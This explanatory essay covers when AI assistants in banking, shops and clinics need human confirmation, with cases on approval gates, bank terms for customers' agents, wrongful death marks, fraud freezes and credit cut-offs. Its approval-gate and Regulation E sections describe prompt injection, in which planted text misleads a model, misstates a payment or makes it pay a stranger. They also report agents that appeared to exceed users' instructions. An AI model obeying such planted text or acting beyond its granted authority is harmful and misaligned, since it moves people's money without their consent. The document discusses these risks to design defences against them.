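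Dual control suits a large payment from a company's account. One employee prepares a transfer of £250,000, and another independently checks the supplier's bank details and releases it. A fraudster has to deceive two people, and a dishonest employee needs an accomplice. An AI assistant can fill in the form but does not count as one of the two people. If the assistant prepares the payment and one employee releases it, the payment has only staff approval, not dual control.

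Online banking can remove the protection of a two-signature rule without the company noticing. Under Wells Fargo's agreement of May 2026, a two-signature requirement does not apply to electronic transfers, so any one authorised representative, or an assistant logged in as one, can send money online that would need two signatures on a cheque.

A standing mandate suits a recurring bill, for example "pay my electricity supplier up to £150 a month until December". It relaxes the rule that each confirmation covers one action, and the customer sets limits on recipient, amount and time instead of approving exact figures for each payment. AWS notes that people then exercise judgement when they grant the permission rather than when the action takes place. It advises tying each grant to a specific operation or resource, keeping it revocable, and excluding riskier operations or asking again at set intervals.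 It rules out any grant that approves all future operations of a type without limits.

American payment law recognises a narrow version of this. The official staff comments reproduced in Chan Robles' *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205* treat monthly bill payments as preauthorised if they happen without further action by the consumer, but not if the consumer has to start each one. The regulation, as published by Lexaris, also requires preauthorised transfers to recur at substantially regular intervals. Transfers that an assistant makes whenever it finds a better interest rate do not meet that requirement, even if its owner has set careful limits.

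### Whose yes it has to be

Even a well-designed confirmation screen cannot give someone authority they lack. A shopper who tells a shop's AI assistant "yes, apply the 40% discount" has not authorized the discount, even if she saw the exact amount and answered before the order went through. The money is the shop's, so she can only accept a discount that the shop offers. Permission has to come from an employee who may give such discounts, or from a promotion that the shop has already approved. Likewise, a shop employee cannot agree on the shopper's behalf to charge her card for a more expensive model.

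In a clinic, the same action often needs both kinds of authority. If an assistant proposes to book a patient for a biopsy, a doctor must confirm that it is medically appropriate, and the patient must decide to undergo it. A nurse who clicks "approve" because the patient would surely agree has only predicted the patient's answer. If the patient cannot decide, the decision must come from someone the law allows to make it for them, not from whichever employee is on duty.

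Such an action needs both confirmations, and neither person checks the other's work. A hospital that records them in a single "approved" field cannot tell later which confirmation it received.

### How an approval gate works

An approval gate is software that holds a tool call until someone confirms it, whatever the model outputs. AWS describes one that a company can build from standard parts.

1. The assistant requests an operation, for instance a refund of $400 on order 123. The gate receives the call and does not run it.
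2. A classifier made of fixed rules decides whether the call may run at once, needs one reviewer, or needs several. It can take account of circumstances such as the time of day or a recent burst of similar requests.
3. If the call needs approval, the gate saves the relevant background, pauses the task and issues a token, which is a unique code for this request.
4. An approval application shows the request to a reviewer. When the reviewer answers, the application returns the token with a yes or a no, and the task resumes or fails accordingly.
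5. If nobody answers before the deadline, the gate passes the request to another reviewer or blocks it.
6. A log records who reviewed the request, what they decided and when.

AWS requires fixed rules in step 2 because planted text could also mislead a model that classified the calls. A model may suggest a classification, but it must be checked against the rules.

The reviewer's approval should cover what the system then does. After approval, the gate should run the call it saved, with the same order number and amount, rather than have the model generate the call again. The question should also show the reviewer the call's actual values, because if the model wrote the question itself, a planted instruction could make it describe a $900 payment as a $9 one. With the user-confirmation feature in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, the application receives the function's name and values and presents them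 to the user.

The model reads an instruction in the prompt, such as "Always ask a manager before refunding more than $50," together with the customer's messages. The instruction makes an unapproved refund less likely, but the model can still overlook it, misjudge the amount or follow a contrary instruction hidden in a returns note. With a gate, the $400 refund waits for a manager even if the model makes all of these mistakes. IMDA therefore recommends restricting tools directly instead of telling the agent not to use them, especially for riskier actions.

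A gate with a $50 refund limit will allow a $40 refund on the wrong order. IMDA acknowledges that model-based safeguards can work better when a risk is hard to define with fixed rules. Prompting the assistant to clarify ambiguous requests may also prevent the wrong tool call from reaching the gate.

### Singapore's three documents

IMDA's framework, last updated in May 2026, is the most specific of Singapore's documents about when an AI assistant should stop and ask. It recommends human approval at four kinds of checkpoint.

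- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making final decisions in healthcare or doing something that may create liability.
- Irreversible actions, among which IMDA includes permanent deletion, payments and sending communications.
- Unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work.
- Limits that users set for themselves, for instance on purchases above a certain amount.

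For high-risk actions, an organisation can also require the reviewer to write down a reason before answering.

The second item, taken literally, would cover even a shop's delivery updates, but IMDA also warns that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow is impractical at scale. At one of its levels of autonomy, the agent asks for confirmation only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. Institutions therefore have to choose the amounts themselves, so two banks could follow the framework with very different limits.

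Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a July 2026 white paper from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) and industry, describes a checkpoint that could apply such limits. According to Fintech News Singapore, the checkpoint can let an action run, reject it, refer it to a person, or let it run and flag it for monitoring. A bank could use it to allow a £180 payment under a customer's £200 mandate, refer a £260 payment to a person, and reject any payment from an agent the bank does not recognise.

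An institution can build the checks into the agent, which then produces a record before each action, or install a gateway that intercepts calls from agents it already has. The gateway is closer to an approval gate in the strict sense because it doesn't rely on the agent to submit its own actions for checking. The paper includes examples from Mastercard, Visa, OCBC and other companies. SAFR is not binding, and Baker McKenzie (2026) points out that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation and does not anticipate what future guidance will require.

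The guidelines that MAS published on 7 October 2026 set regulatory expectations for AI in general. According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026), a bank remains accountable for the AI in its services even if another company built it. Basic policies are enough for uses such as proofreading emails, while AI for credit decisions or insurance underwriting needs much stricter controls. From 7 October 2027, institutions must have an inventory of their AI and be able to assess its risks. They have until 8 October 2028 to put testing, monitoring and strict human control in place. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on additional requirements for agents, so for now Singaporean banks have no binding list of agent actions that a person must approve.

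### American banks and outside assistants

The Singaporean documents mostly concern assistants that an institution has chosen or can identify. In the autumn of 2026, American banks had to deal with assistants that their customers had chosen. Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant, in September. Some customers gave assistants their banking usernames and passwords, which let the assistants log in to the bank's website and press the same buttons as the customer.

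In mid-October, three large institutions confirmed that they block such logins, while Wells Fargo rewrote its terms instead. A legal update in the National Law Review (2026) compares the four.

| Institution | What it did | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Refuses to let outside agents act inside accounts or log in with customers' credentials | Read-only data, such as balances, through providers such as Plaid |
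| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents that try to move clients' money, 10 to 20 times a week | Is developing connections that give information but cannot move money |
| Citigroup | Bars outside agents from logging in or transacting on its platforms | Limited read-only access through certain providers |
| Wells Fargo | Makes customers responsible for their agents' transactions from 24 November | Agents may log in, though the bank can restrict or end their access |

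Read-only access lets an assistant analyse spending or warn about a low balance, but leaves payments to the customer. The assistant gets its own limited connection and never needs the password. The Paypers (2026) reports that Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments that AI authorises, and that it wants a human to approve money leaving an account. This approval is customer confirmation. None of the other banks' reported measures lets an assistant make a payment once the customer confirms it.

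There is little evidence of harm so far. Axios reported that some agents appeared to have exceeded their users' instructions, but Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, summarising the Axios and Reuters reports of 22 October, found no confirmed case of a customer losing money. Morgan Stanley also began blocking outside agents, although its spokesperson said it had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. The banks' blocks are better understood as precautions than as responses to known losses.

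### Terms that turn access into authorisation

In late October and November, the banks moved from blocking assistants to deciding who pays for their mistakes. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) tells customers that the bank may treat a request from an outside AI tool as if the customer had made it. Realtid reports that this includes actions beyond the authority the customer gave. The customer must also withdraw the tool's access in time, keep proof of the withdrawal, and show it to the bank on request.

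Other institutions adopted similar terms. JPMorgan's updated agreement treats a customer who gives an agent access as having authorised everything the agent does. It took effect on 27 October, according to More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*, though the National Law Review gives 1 January 2027. Citi, PNC and Citizens followed in November, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, and Citi's terms make the customer responsible even if somebody hacks the agent. Those terms do not apply to Citi's own AI tools. The retailer Target now classifies purchases made through AI agents as customer-authorised, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026).

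Sharing a password does not have all five parts of a valid yes, so it does not confirm any particular payment. The customer has not seen an amount or recipient and has not been told the consequence. The terms determine who bears the loss when a payment goes wrong, but they do not establish that anyone agreed to the payment.

Banks have some reason to put the loss on the customer, who chose the assistant and gave it instructions the bank never saw. Wells Fargo already applied the same rule to delegates, the people a customer appoints to use the account. Under its May 2026 agreement, a delegate's acts count as authorised even if the customer did not want or intend them. But each delegate must have a separate username, and the bank offers tools that can limit a delegate to viewing the account. An assistant with the customer's own password has neither restriction, so the customer takes on the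 same responsibility with much less control.

### What Regulation E protects

A bank's contract alone cannot settle what counts as confirmation, because federal law protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers. Regulation E implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act for debit cards and most electronic payments from consumers' accounts. According to Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier*, a consumer who gives adequate notice is generally liable for at most $500 of the loss, or $50 under a parallel rule for credit cards, and the bank bears the rest.

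An unauthorised transfer is one that somebody other than the consumer starts, without actual authority, and from which the consumer gets no benefit. The statute, quoted in National Law Review's *Fraud Exception to Unauthorized Electronic Transfers Under the Electronic Funds Transfer Act*, excludes transfers made by someone to whom the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access, unless she has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. If she lends her nephew her card and PIN to withdraw $50 and he takes $500, she normally bears the loss.

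Whether an AI assistant is like the nephew depends partly on how Regulation E defines "person". The definition covers human beings and organisations, so it includes the company that runs the assistant but not the software. A bank can argue that a customer who types her password into Muse has given it to Meta. If the assistant runs entirely on her own computer, the bank can argue instead that she made the transfer herself with a tool. Under either argument, if the assistant misreads a $90 bill as $900, the customer probably has no claim for an unauthorised transfer.

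When a fraudster tricks a consumer into sharing account details, however, the consumer has not "furnished" access and the resulting transfers are unauthorised, according to 2021 answers in the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*. This rule would cover transfers by a criminal who sets up a fake assistant to collect passwords. Under Regulation E, the bank also cannot consider the customer's carelessness when deciding her liability. Terms that make her pay for such transfers would conflict with the regulation, and as Black Enterprise notes, the banks' warnings do not automatically override federal protections.

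Prompt injection falls between these cases. The customer willingly gave her password to a genuine assistant, and a stranger then planted text that made it pay him. The bank could argue that nobody tricked her into sharing the password, but she could reply that she never gave the stranger access or authority. The same difficulty arises if thieves steal her password from the assistant's provider, though her argument is stronger there because of how the CFPB treats stolen access details. According to The Paypers, regulators believe the law may need clarification on how customers authorise autonomous systems and who is liable for errors.

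The exception also bears on Wells Fargo's demand for proof of revocation. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asks in Realtid's account what happens if a customer correctly orders her agent to stop and it carries on. Under the statute, once the customer tells the bank, the exception no longer covers later transfers by the person she named, whatever evidence she has kept of her instruction to the agent. A customer who only switches the assistant off in its own settings, without telling the bank, is in a weaker position.

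Shops also need proof that the cardholder properly authorised a payment made by a personal AI assistant. If the cardholder disputes the purchase, the card networks' rules can shift the loss to the shop unless it has that proof. According to Mondaq's article, shops without accepted proof of what the customer told her agent are likely to fall back on fraud controls that block such purchases. A signed record that the shopper approved the item and price would help both the shop and the shopper more than a clause declaring every agent's purchase authorised.

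### Security, deposits and the case for customer-directed assistants

The banks' security argument is strong when customers share their passwords with an assistant. As the National Law Review explains, an assistant that logs in as the customer has all of the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate audit trail. Sharing access this way also undermines multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code, because the customer passes the check and then hands over access. If a payment goes wrong, the bank can't tell whether the customer, the assistant or an attacker made it.

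The banks also have a commercial reason to keep assistants out. American checking accounts pay an average of about 0.1%, and Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, has warned that assistants could automatically move the money into alternatives that pay 3.3% to 5%. A household with $10,000 in such an account would then earn $330 to $500 a year instead of $10. The Paypers reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits on which they pay no interest. Paying 3% would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. Slok is also concerned about borrowers, because banks use these cheap deposits to fund loans.

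David Sacks, a technology investor, argues that banks should support assistants that customers direct. In remarks quoted in The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026), he says most of the activity Axios described was customers sharing their own credentials, which may break a bank's terms but is not a cyberattack. He points to American Express, which Muse users can connect through an authorised link that they can limit and revoke. His disagreement with the banks is limited, though, because he calls read-only access a sensible interim step and accepts that full write access with a customer's credentials is a different kind of risk.

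The main question is whether an assistant should be able to start a payment through a channel the bank controls. The bank could show the recipient and amount in its own app and send nothing until the customer approves. This would answer most of the security objections, because the assistant would never hold the password and the bank would have its own record of the approval. It would not protect the bank's deposits, since a customer could still approve a monthly transfer to a better account at another bank. A bank that refused even this kind of payment would need a reason other than the danger of shared passwords.

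Singapore is trying to build such a channel. In a 19 November speech, covered in The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, MAS managing director Chia Der Jiun advised consumers not to share their logins, as the American banks had. He also announced a "know your agent" protocol, through which a bank would learn the agent's identity, which customer it represents and what it is allowed to do. A planned trial will let customers' agents make payments with digital money once the bank or payment provider has verified their authority and applied its own risk controls.

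## Changes of status

An AI assistant can cut a customer off from her money just by changing her account's status. A status is a field in a record that other systems and people act on. At a bank, an account may be open, frozen or closed, a loan current or delinquent, and a customer living or deceased. A shop records an order as placed, cancelled or returned, and a clinic records a patient as booked or discharged.

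A status field is easy to change back, but other systems may act on the new status in the meantime. Suppose a shop's AI assistant cancels the wrong order, one for the last coat in its size. The warehouse software puts the coat back on sale, and another shopper buys it. An employee can set the order back to "placed" in a few seconds, but the shop no longer has the coat.

A change of status is often irreversible, because outsiders often learn of it within hours. Waghmare and Sufi count a change as reversible only if no outsider has seen it or acted on it. Their test suits status changes better than the looser classification by Hsu and colleagues, who list updates to customer records as reversible. That classification is right for corrections such as fixing a misspelt street name.

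### One wrong death mark

The Financial Ombudsman Service settles complaints against British banks and publishes its decisions. One of them, *DRN-4544993*, concerns a customer it calls Mrs T, whom Barclays marked as deceased after receiving a death certificate for somebody with her name and date of birth. In April 2022 she learned that a direct debit had been returned unpaid. The company she was trying to pay told her that, according to Barclays, she was dead.

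She rang Barclays to have the mark corrected, but the bank at first refused to speak to her because its records listed her as dead and her account as closed. Staff at her local branch accepted that the bank had made a mistake, and Barclays removed the mark in early May.

In August, Barclays staff mistakenly linked her to the dead person again. This time the bank also took her name off a joint current account, a joint mortgage and a business account. It had told credit reference agencies, which keep borrowing records for lenders, that she was dead, and other banks rejected her account applications for several months. Her father died during this period, and without a working card or online banking, she had to ask for cash at a branch to pay for his funeral.

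Removing the mark undid only part of the damage. Barclays sent a new debit card in October and expected the agencies to take six to eight weeks to correct their files. Mrs T had to contact companies herself to restore her direct debits, and had to reinstate her health plan. She did not get her overdraft back, because after a gap a bank must check again whether a customer can afford one. The ombudsman raised her compensation from £300 to £800 and told Barclays to refund what she had spent on monitoring her credit file.

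Other banks have recorded living customers as dead on equally thin evidence. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4928967*, a widow reported her husband's death and Halifax recorded her as dead too, so her mortgage payment failed. Lenders in the United States often make this error by applying the "deceased" code to both holders of a joint account, according to The Markup's *What to Do If the Bank Says You're Dead* (2020). In *Lloyds Bank wrongly declares customer DEAD*, Flanders (2021) reports that Lloyds misread data from a death notification service and that the customer found out when his utility companies emailed him.

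An assistant that matched a solicitor's letter reporting a death to a customer record would probably rely on the name and date of birth. An employee who looked only at those fields would approve the match even if it was wrong. Staff approval helps here only if the employee checks something new, for instance by ringing the customer on a number the bank already holds, because a customer who is still alive can correct the mistake.

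### Acting at once or waiting for proof

Banks have a good reason to act quickly on a report of death, since a customer who has died cannot notice theft from their account. In June 2023 somebody told a Barclays branch that a customer, Mr S, had died in 2020. The bank immediately froze his current account and credit card without proof of death. It told the Financial Ombudsman Service that it has to react at once to protect customers' money (*DRN-4889345*). When Mr S, who was alive, contacted Barclays, it promised to restore his access within 48 hours but took more than a week.

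TSB usually waits for the death certificate, and in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6020414*, payments continued to leave a dead man's account until it arrived. A person's approval does not always keep the money safe either. *Inadequate bank checks led to fraudsters accessing customer accounts*, from the Channel Islands' financial ombudsman (CIFO), describes a death marker that referred every attempted transaction to the bank's bereavement team. The team wrote to somebody it believed was the widow, and a fraudster took all the money.

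These cases support an immediate hold on payments, which an assistant could place on its own. They give no reason to close the account, tell credit agencies or send the balance elsewhere before an employee has verified the death. In May 2025, Lloyds sent about £20,000 of a living customer's money to a dead man's solicitors, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5737827*. The customer discovered the mistake himself. The money came back the next day and Lloyds offered him £1,014, but he had to rearrange his payments around a new account.

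Even a short hold needs somebody available to lift it. The Co-operative Bank froze a customer's accounts on the Friday before a bank holiday weekend, after a solicitor reported the death of a neighbour with the same postcode. She rang on the Saturday, but the bank did not start fixing the problem until Tuesday, and her card did not work again until the following Monday. Meanwhile, she could not pay a parking penalty by card, and the debt went to a collection agency. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4793620* records that the bank agreed to pay her £450 plus the £110 this added to the penalty.

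### How often it happens

The Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays American retirement and disability benefits, recorded 5.6 million deaths in 2025 and found that 12,504 of the records (0.22%) were wrong, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026). The figure includes only the errors that SSA found and does not measure how often banks attach a correct death report to the wrong customer.

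If a British bank had the same error rate and paid £1,000 in compensation for each mistake, the average cost would be about £2.20 per death report. A bank that considered only this cost would therefore spend very little on checking.

Stricter screening can cause other errors. SSA shares its death records with other agencies to help them prevent fraud, but it withholds 941,383 records under criteria meant to keep living people off the list. The SSA Office of the Inspector General has warned that leaving out death records could lead agencies to pay benefits to dead people.

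### Correcting the copies

A wrong status can remain in other companies' records after the original record has changed. In April 2002 the retailer Sears received an unsigned letter reporting the death of a card holder listed in its records as James N. Mc Owen. The letter gave no date or place of death. Sears closed the account and reported the death to credit bureaus (the American equivalent of credit reference agencies), which added it to the file of James McKeown, who was alive. *McKeown v. Sears Roebuck & Co* (2004), a decision of the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, describes what followed.

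McKeown found the deceased mark a year later, when he wanted a $440,000 mortgage. In place of a credit score, the bureau Trans Union had printed "Not scored: deceased." He disputed both the mark and the wrong name. Trans Union reduced his complaint to a two-character code that left out the dispute about the name. Sears replied that it had verified the account as reported. In June a local bank refused him a loan because he had no score.

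On 2 July Sears told McKeown's wife that it had removed every "deceased" code. It then instructed Trans Union to correct the remarks field, but a second field still contained a code for "deceased", so Trans Union's software changed nothing. Sears sent a correction for the second field in mid-July. By then McKeown had settled for a mortgage with a rate fixed for only five years. The court let his credit-reporting claims proceed but ruled out damages for the difference in mortgage terms.

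In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets consumers dispute such entries. A credit bureau generally has 30 days to investigate, and the lender that supplied the information must investigate too. In Wood v. Credit One Bank, a man said an identity thief had opened a card account in his name. The court held that the bank had not reasonably investigated his disputes, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Cursory Investigations and Misleading Reporting Leads to Partial Summary Judgment Win* (2017). Capital One agreed to a $2.4 million settlement over claims that it reported living cardholders as dead and failed to investigate their disputes properly. It denies wrongdoing, according to ClaimDepot's *Capital One Credit Card Holder $2.4M Class Action Settlement*.

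These duties mostly begin after the harm is done. The McKeown court found it reasonable for bureaus to accept Sears's information until they had notice of a problem. In *Anderson v. Trans Union LLC* (2005), a bank's "deceased" mark kept returning to the plaintiffs' credit reports, yet the same court held the bureau had met its obligations. Since a bureau may lawfully rely on what a lender sends, the lender's own check may be the only one before the mark spreads.

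Article 16 of the UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law, gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected without undue delay. Article 19 requires the organisation to tell everyone who received the data about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. To comply, a bank needs a record of where it sent each status. The correction does not oblige a lender to reopen an application it has already refused.

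### Closures, late marks and cancellations

Before an assistant permanently closes an account that the customer has not asked to close, staff should approve the closure and the customer should have received notice. In March 2025, NatWest's Jersey business wrote to a customer at an address where she was not living, saying it would close her account on 21 June. It emailed her the letter on 26 June, five days after the closing date, according to CIFO's *Ombudsman Decision*. An assistant that checked only whether the bank had sent the notice on time would have approved this closure. Customers can also find it hard to get their money back afterwards. In CIFO's *Advance notification of bank account closure*, a customer who had been given 60 days' notice complained that retrieving his funds from the bank's holding account was onerous.

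A delinquency mark records that a borrower has missed payments. Other lenders see it and may refuse credit, cut a limit or charge more. Lenders sometimes credit payments to the wrong place, so a borrower marked delinquent may have paid. According to the CFPB's *In the Matter of Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.* (2022), Wells Fargo repossessed some cars even though the borrowers had made a payment or an agreement to prevent it. The bank set aside more than $246 million for repossession-related harm to nearly 850,000 loan accounts. It neither admitted nor denied the findings.

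An assistant could safely draft a delinquency mark and search for missing payments. An employee should approve the mark before it goes to a credit bureau, and the borrower should first have a few days to send proof of payment. This would slightly delay correct marks, with little harm to other lenders. When the assistant drafts marks for thousands of loans at once, the employee should check the rule that selects the loans. The order against Wells Fargo describes an error that, from 2013 to 2018, wrongly identified about 190 mortgage borrowers as dead and denied them a chance at easier loan terms.

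Cancelling an order needs fewer safeguards when the shopper asks for it. If she types "cancel order 132", her instruction is specific enough to count as confirmation, unless cancelling has a cost she has not seen. If she writes "I don't want the blue one any more" and has two orders containing something blue, the assistant should name the item and ask her to confirm. A shop can also make mistaken cancellations reversible by keeping the stock reserved for half an hour after each cancellation. If the shop itself wants to cancel the order, for example because it suspects fraud, an employee should decide.

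Cancelled appointments are harder to restore because another patient may take the slot. A patient who writes "I can't make Tuesday" may want to move the appointment, not give up treatment. Before cancelling, the assistant should state which appointment she will lose and when the next one is available. If she confirms, a receptionist does not need to approve the cancellation as well, and cancelling promptly lets the clinic offer the slot to another patient.

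Discharge is a medical decision, so a clinician has to confirm it. When an outpatient clinic marks a patient as discharged, it stops arranging follow-up. If an assistant discharges a patient because she missed two visits, her name may disappear from the list that staff use to notice missing patients. She may also assume that the clinic will write to her when her next visit is due, so nobody complains about the mistake.

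### Fraud blocks

Requiring confirmation for a fraud block on a card payment is impractical, because the card system has to approve or decline the payment in a fraction of a second while the customer stands at the till. Waiting for an employee to review every suspicious payment would hold up the queue. If the review came after the payment went through, a thief would already have left with the goods. A mistaken decline can embarrass the customer, but she can often pay another way.

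This argument weakens as the block grows longer and covers more of the customer's money. Suppose one in five flagged accounts is under attack, blocking each of those prevents a $400 loss, and blocking any other flagged account costs the customer $25 a day. On average, a block saves 0.2 × $400 = $80 and costs 0.8 × $25 = $20 a day, so it is worthwhile if somebody resolves the case within four days. After two weeks it has cost $280. These figures are invented, and the real daily cost probably jumps when rent is due.

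Between 2011 and 2016, when Wells Fargo suspected a fraudulent deposit, it typically froze the whole account and the customer's other accounts. The freezes lasted at least two weeks on average and affected more than one million customers, for whom the bank set aside over $160 million, roughly $160 each. The CFPB's order does not separate genuine deposits from fraudulent ones, so it does not show how many of the freezes were false alarms.

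The CFPB blamed a "faulty automated filter" in its announcement, but according to the order, the system picked out accounts for employees to review. If so, customers lost access to all their money even though a person was already involved in the process. The order required the bank to hold only the suspect deposit, or use another less restrictive measure, where that was reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud.

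Bank of America issued prepaid cards that carried unemployment benefits, and cardholders could report payments they had not made. From September 2020, the bank replaced individual review of these reports with software that checked each one for three indicators of fraud. If the software found any, the bank rejected the claim. During most of the next six months, it also froze the account. According to the CFPB's *In the Matter of Bank of America, N.A* (2022), the bank relied on the software alone for claims from more than 100,000 cardholders and wrongly rejected claims from tens of thousands of people in California. People went weeks or months without benefits, and some faced eviction or lost their cars. The bank paid a $100 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

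Californians generally had to prove their identity to the state's employment department before the bank would unfreeze their accounts. In August 2020 the department was answering and resolving only 1% of its calls. In March 2021 the bank switched from freezes to blocks. A block also stopped every transaction, but cardholders could lift it by verifying their identity with the bank itself. The bank's earlier rejection letters in California had not mentioned the freeze.

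A short protective hold should cover as little money as possible, come with an immediate notice, and give the customer a working way to end it. It should also expire at a set time unless an employee finds a reason to extend it. Otherwise, the money of a customer who cannot get through by telephone may stay frozen indefinitely. With these limits, automatic action followed by prompt human review is enough for a declined payment or a held deposit. Freezing a whole account should need staff approval first. If money is leaving too fast to wait for approval, an employee should review the freeze within hours, whether or not the customer complains.

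Under Regulation E, a bank normally has ten business days to investigate a disputed transfer. It can take 45 days, or 90 in some cases, if it provisionally credits the disputed amount to the customer within those ten days, so the customer has the money during the longer investigation. A similar rule for account freezes could give customers access to enough money for rent and food while the review continues.

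The CFPB's orders are better evidence of what it considered unfair than of what every bank must do today. Wells Fargo has announced that the order against it has ended. In September 2025 the CFPB (2025) also terminated its order against U.S. Bank, which had paid a $15 million penalty in a case over similar benefit cards.

Lifting a block needs more care than imposing one. If a customer has her card frozen because she lost her phone, and then finds the phone, she has lost only a few minutes. But a thief holding the phone would ask the assistant to unfreeze the card, so the assistant should do so only after the customer proves her identity by some means that the phone alone does not provide.

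## Credit decisions, thresholds and limits

A bank's AI assistant can recommend credit, for instance by suggesting a card to a customer or telling a loan officer that an application looks sound. It can also decide one application, change one customer's credit limit, or change a credit threshold, which is a cut-off (such as a minimum score) that settles many credit decisions at once.

These actions can reach the receiving software as similar commands. "Set credit limit, 640 dollars" and "set minimum score, 640" are both valid calls containing one number, but an error in the minimum score affects every applicant rather than one household.

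### When a recommendation becomes a decision

In the United States, an assistant's chat answer can count as a refusal of credit. This can happen even when the assistant only recommends credit, which seems the safest of these actions because somebody else still has to decide. If a customer asks whether she could get a mortgage and the assistant describes the bank's general lending rules, she has only made an inquiry. If it looks at her record and replies that the bank would turn her down because of a past bankruptcy, the bank has denied an application for credit and owes her a notice, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*. The distinction depends on how the lender responds, whatever the customer asked. A bank should therefore either limit the assistant to general information or connect any personal answer to the process that sends notices.

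A recommendation to an employee can also become the decision if the employee always follows it. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A lender may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

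In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered who makes an automated decision about credit. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. The court held that SCHUFA's scoring was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score, in wording quoted by Michalsons, a South African law firm. Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, explain that Article 22 of the GDPR therefore applies to the agency too. The court left a German court to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring.

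The judgment concerns a credit agency, but its reasoning plausibly extends to an assistant that writes recommendations for a loan officer. If the officer accepts all of them within seconds, the bank will struggle to show that she made the decisions. Hsu and colleagues would similarly reject a bank's claim about how much autonomy its agent has if it were clear from the approval logs that people accept the agent's proposals by reflex.

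One example of closer supervision is a loan-origination agent that pulls a credit report, verifies income and fills in the application, but pauses before each write to the bank's systems so that a person can see what will change and approve it. This works for a single application, where the reviewer can check the applicant's documents, but much less well for a change to a credit threshold.

### Moving a cut-off from 620 to 640

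Suppose 100,000 people apply to a lender that approves everyone with a score of at least 620, and an assistant proposes raising the minimum to 640. Suppose also that 8,000 applicants score between 620 and 639, and 9% of them would default on a loan.

| | Minimum score 620 | Minimum score 640 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 70,000 | 62,000 | −8,000 |
| Approved applicants who default | 2,580 | 1,860 | −720 |
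| Approved applicants who repay | 67,420 | 60,140 | −7,280 |
| Approved from a minority group of 20,000 | 12,000 | 9,000 | −3,000 |
| Approved from the other 80,000 | 58,000 | 53,000 | −5,000 |

The change prevents 720 defaults but also refuses 7,280 people who would have repaid, about ten for each default. If a default costs the lender $4,000 and a repaid loan earns $400, the lender avoids $2.88 million of losses but gives up $2.912 million of profit, leaving it $32,000 worse off. If the default rate in this band were 10% instead of 9%, the same change would leave it $320,000 better off.

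Even with accurate predictions, the lender has to choose a cut-off by deciding how much risk to take in a possible recession, how fast to grow, and how many reliable borrowers to turn away. The higher cut-off reduces approvals by 25% in the minority group and about 9% among everyone else, because more of the minority group's members score just above the old minimum. People with authority over the lender's policy and legal risk have to answer for the choice of cut-off.

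Reviewing individual applications would not reveal a bad threshold. An employee who examines a refusal at 630 will find that the assistant applied the rule correctly. The lender needs to review any change to the threshold before it takes effect, using a table like the one above and an estimate of who loses access. Dual control works well for this, provided the second person tests the assumptions behind the assistant's analysis.

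Restoring the old minimum a month later would not fully repair a mistake. The lender could invite the refused applicants back, but some would have lost a house or borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. The lender would also have learned nothing about how applicants between 620 and 639 repay, having stopped lending to them. Lowering the minimum from 640 to 620 causes a different harm. It leads 720 more borrowers to default and damage their credit records, but few people complain when a bank approves them.

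Under the theory of disparate impact, a rule that treats everyone alike can still be discriminatory because it falls harder on one group. A final rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed every reference to this theory from Regulation B, which implements the US ban on lending discrimination in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The firm adds that courts may not agree with the CFPB's reading of the Act. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* warns lenders to keep analyzing disparate impact, since they can still be liable under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. A mortgage lender that moved its minimum credit score to 640 could therefore still face a claim over the lost minority approvals.

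### Reasons for a refusal

The GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) lists the 2026 rule's amendments to the provisions on disparate impact, discouraging applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, but lists none to the notice rules. A lender that takes adverse action, meaning a refusal of credit or certain unfavourable changes to its terms, must still notify the applicant. For a completed application, it has 30 days to do so. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires the notice to a consumer to give specific reasons or explain how to obtain them. Saying only that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

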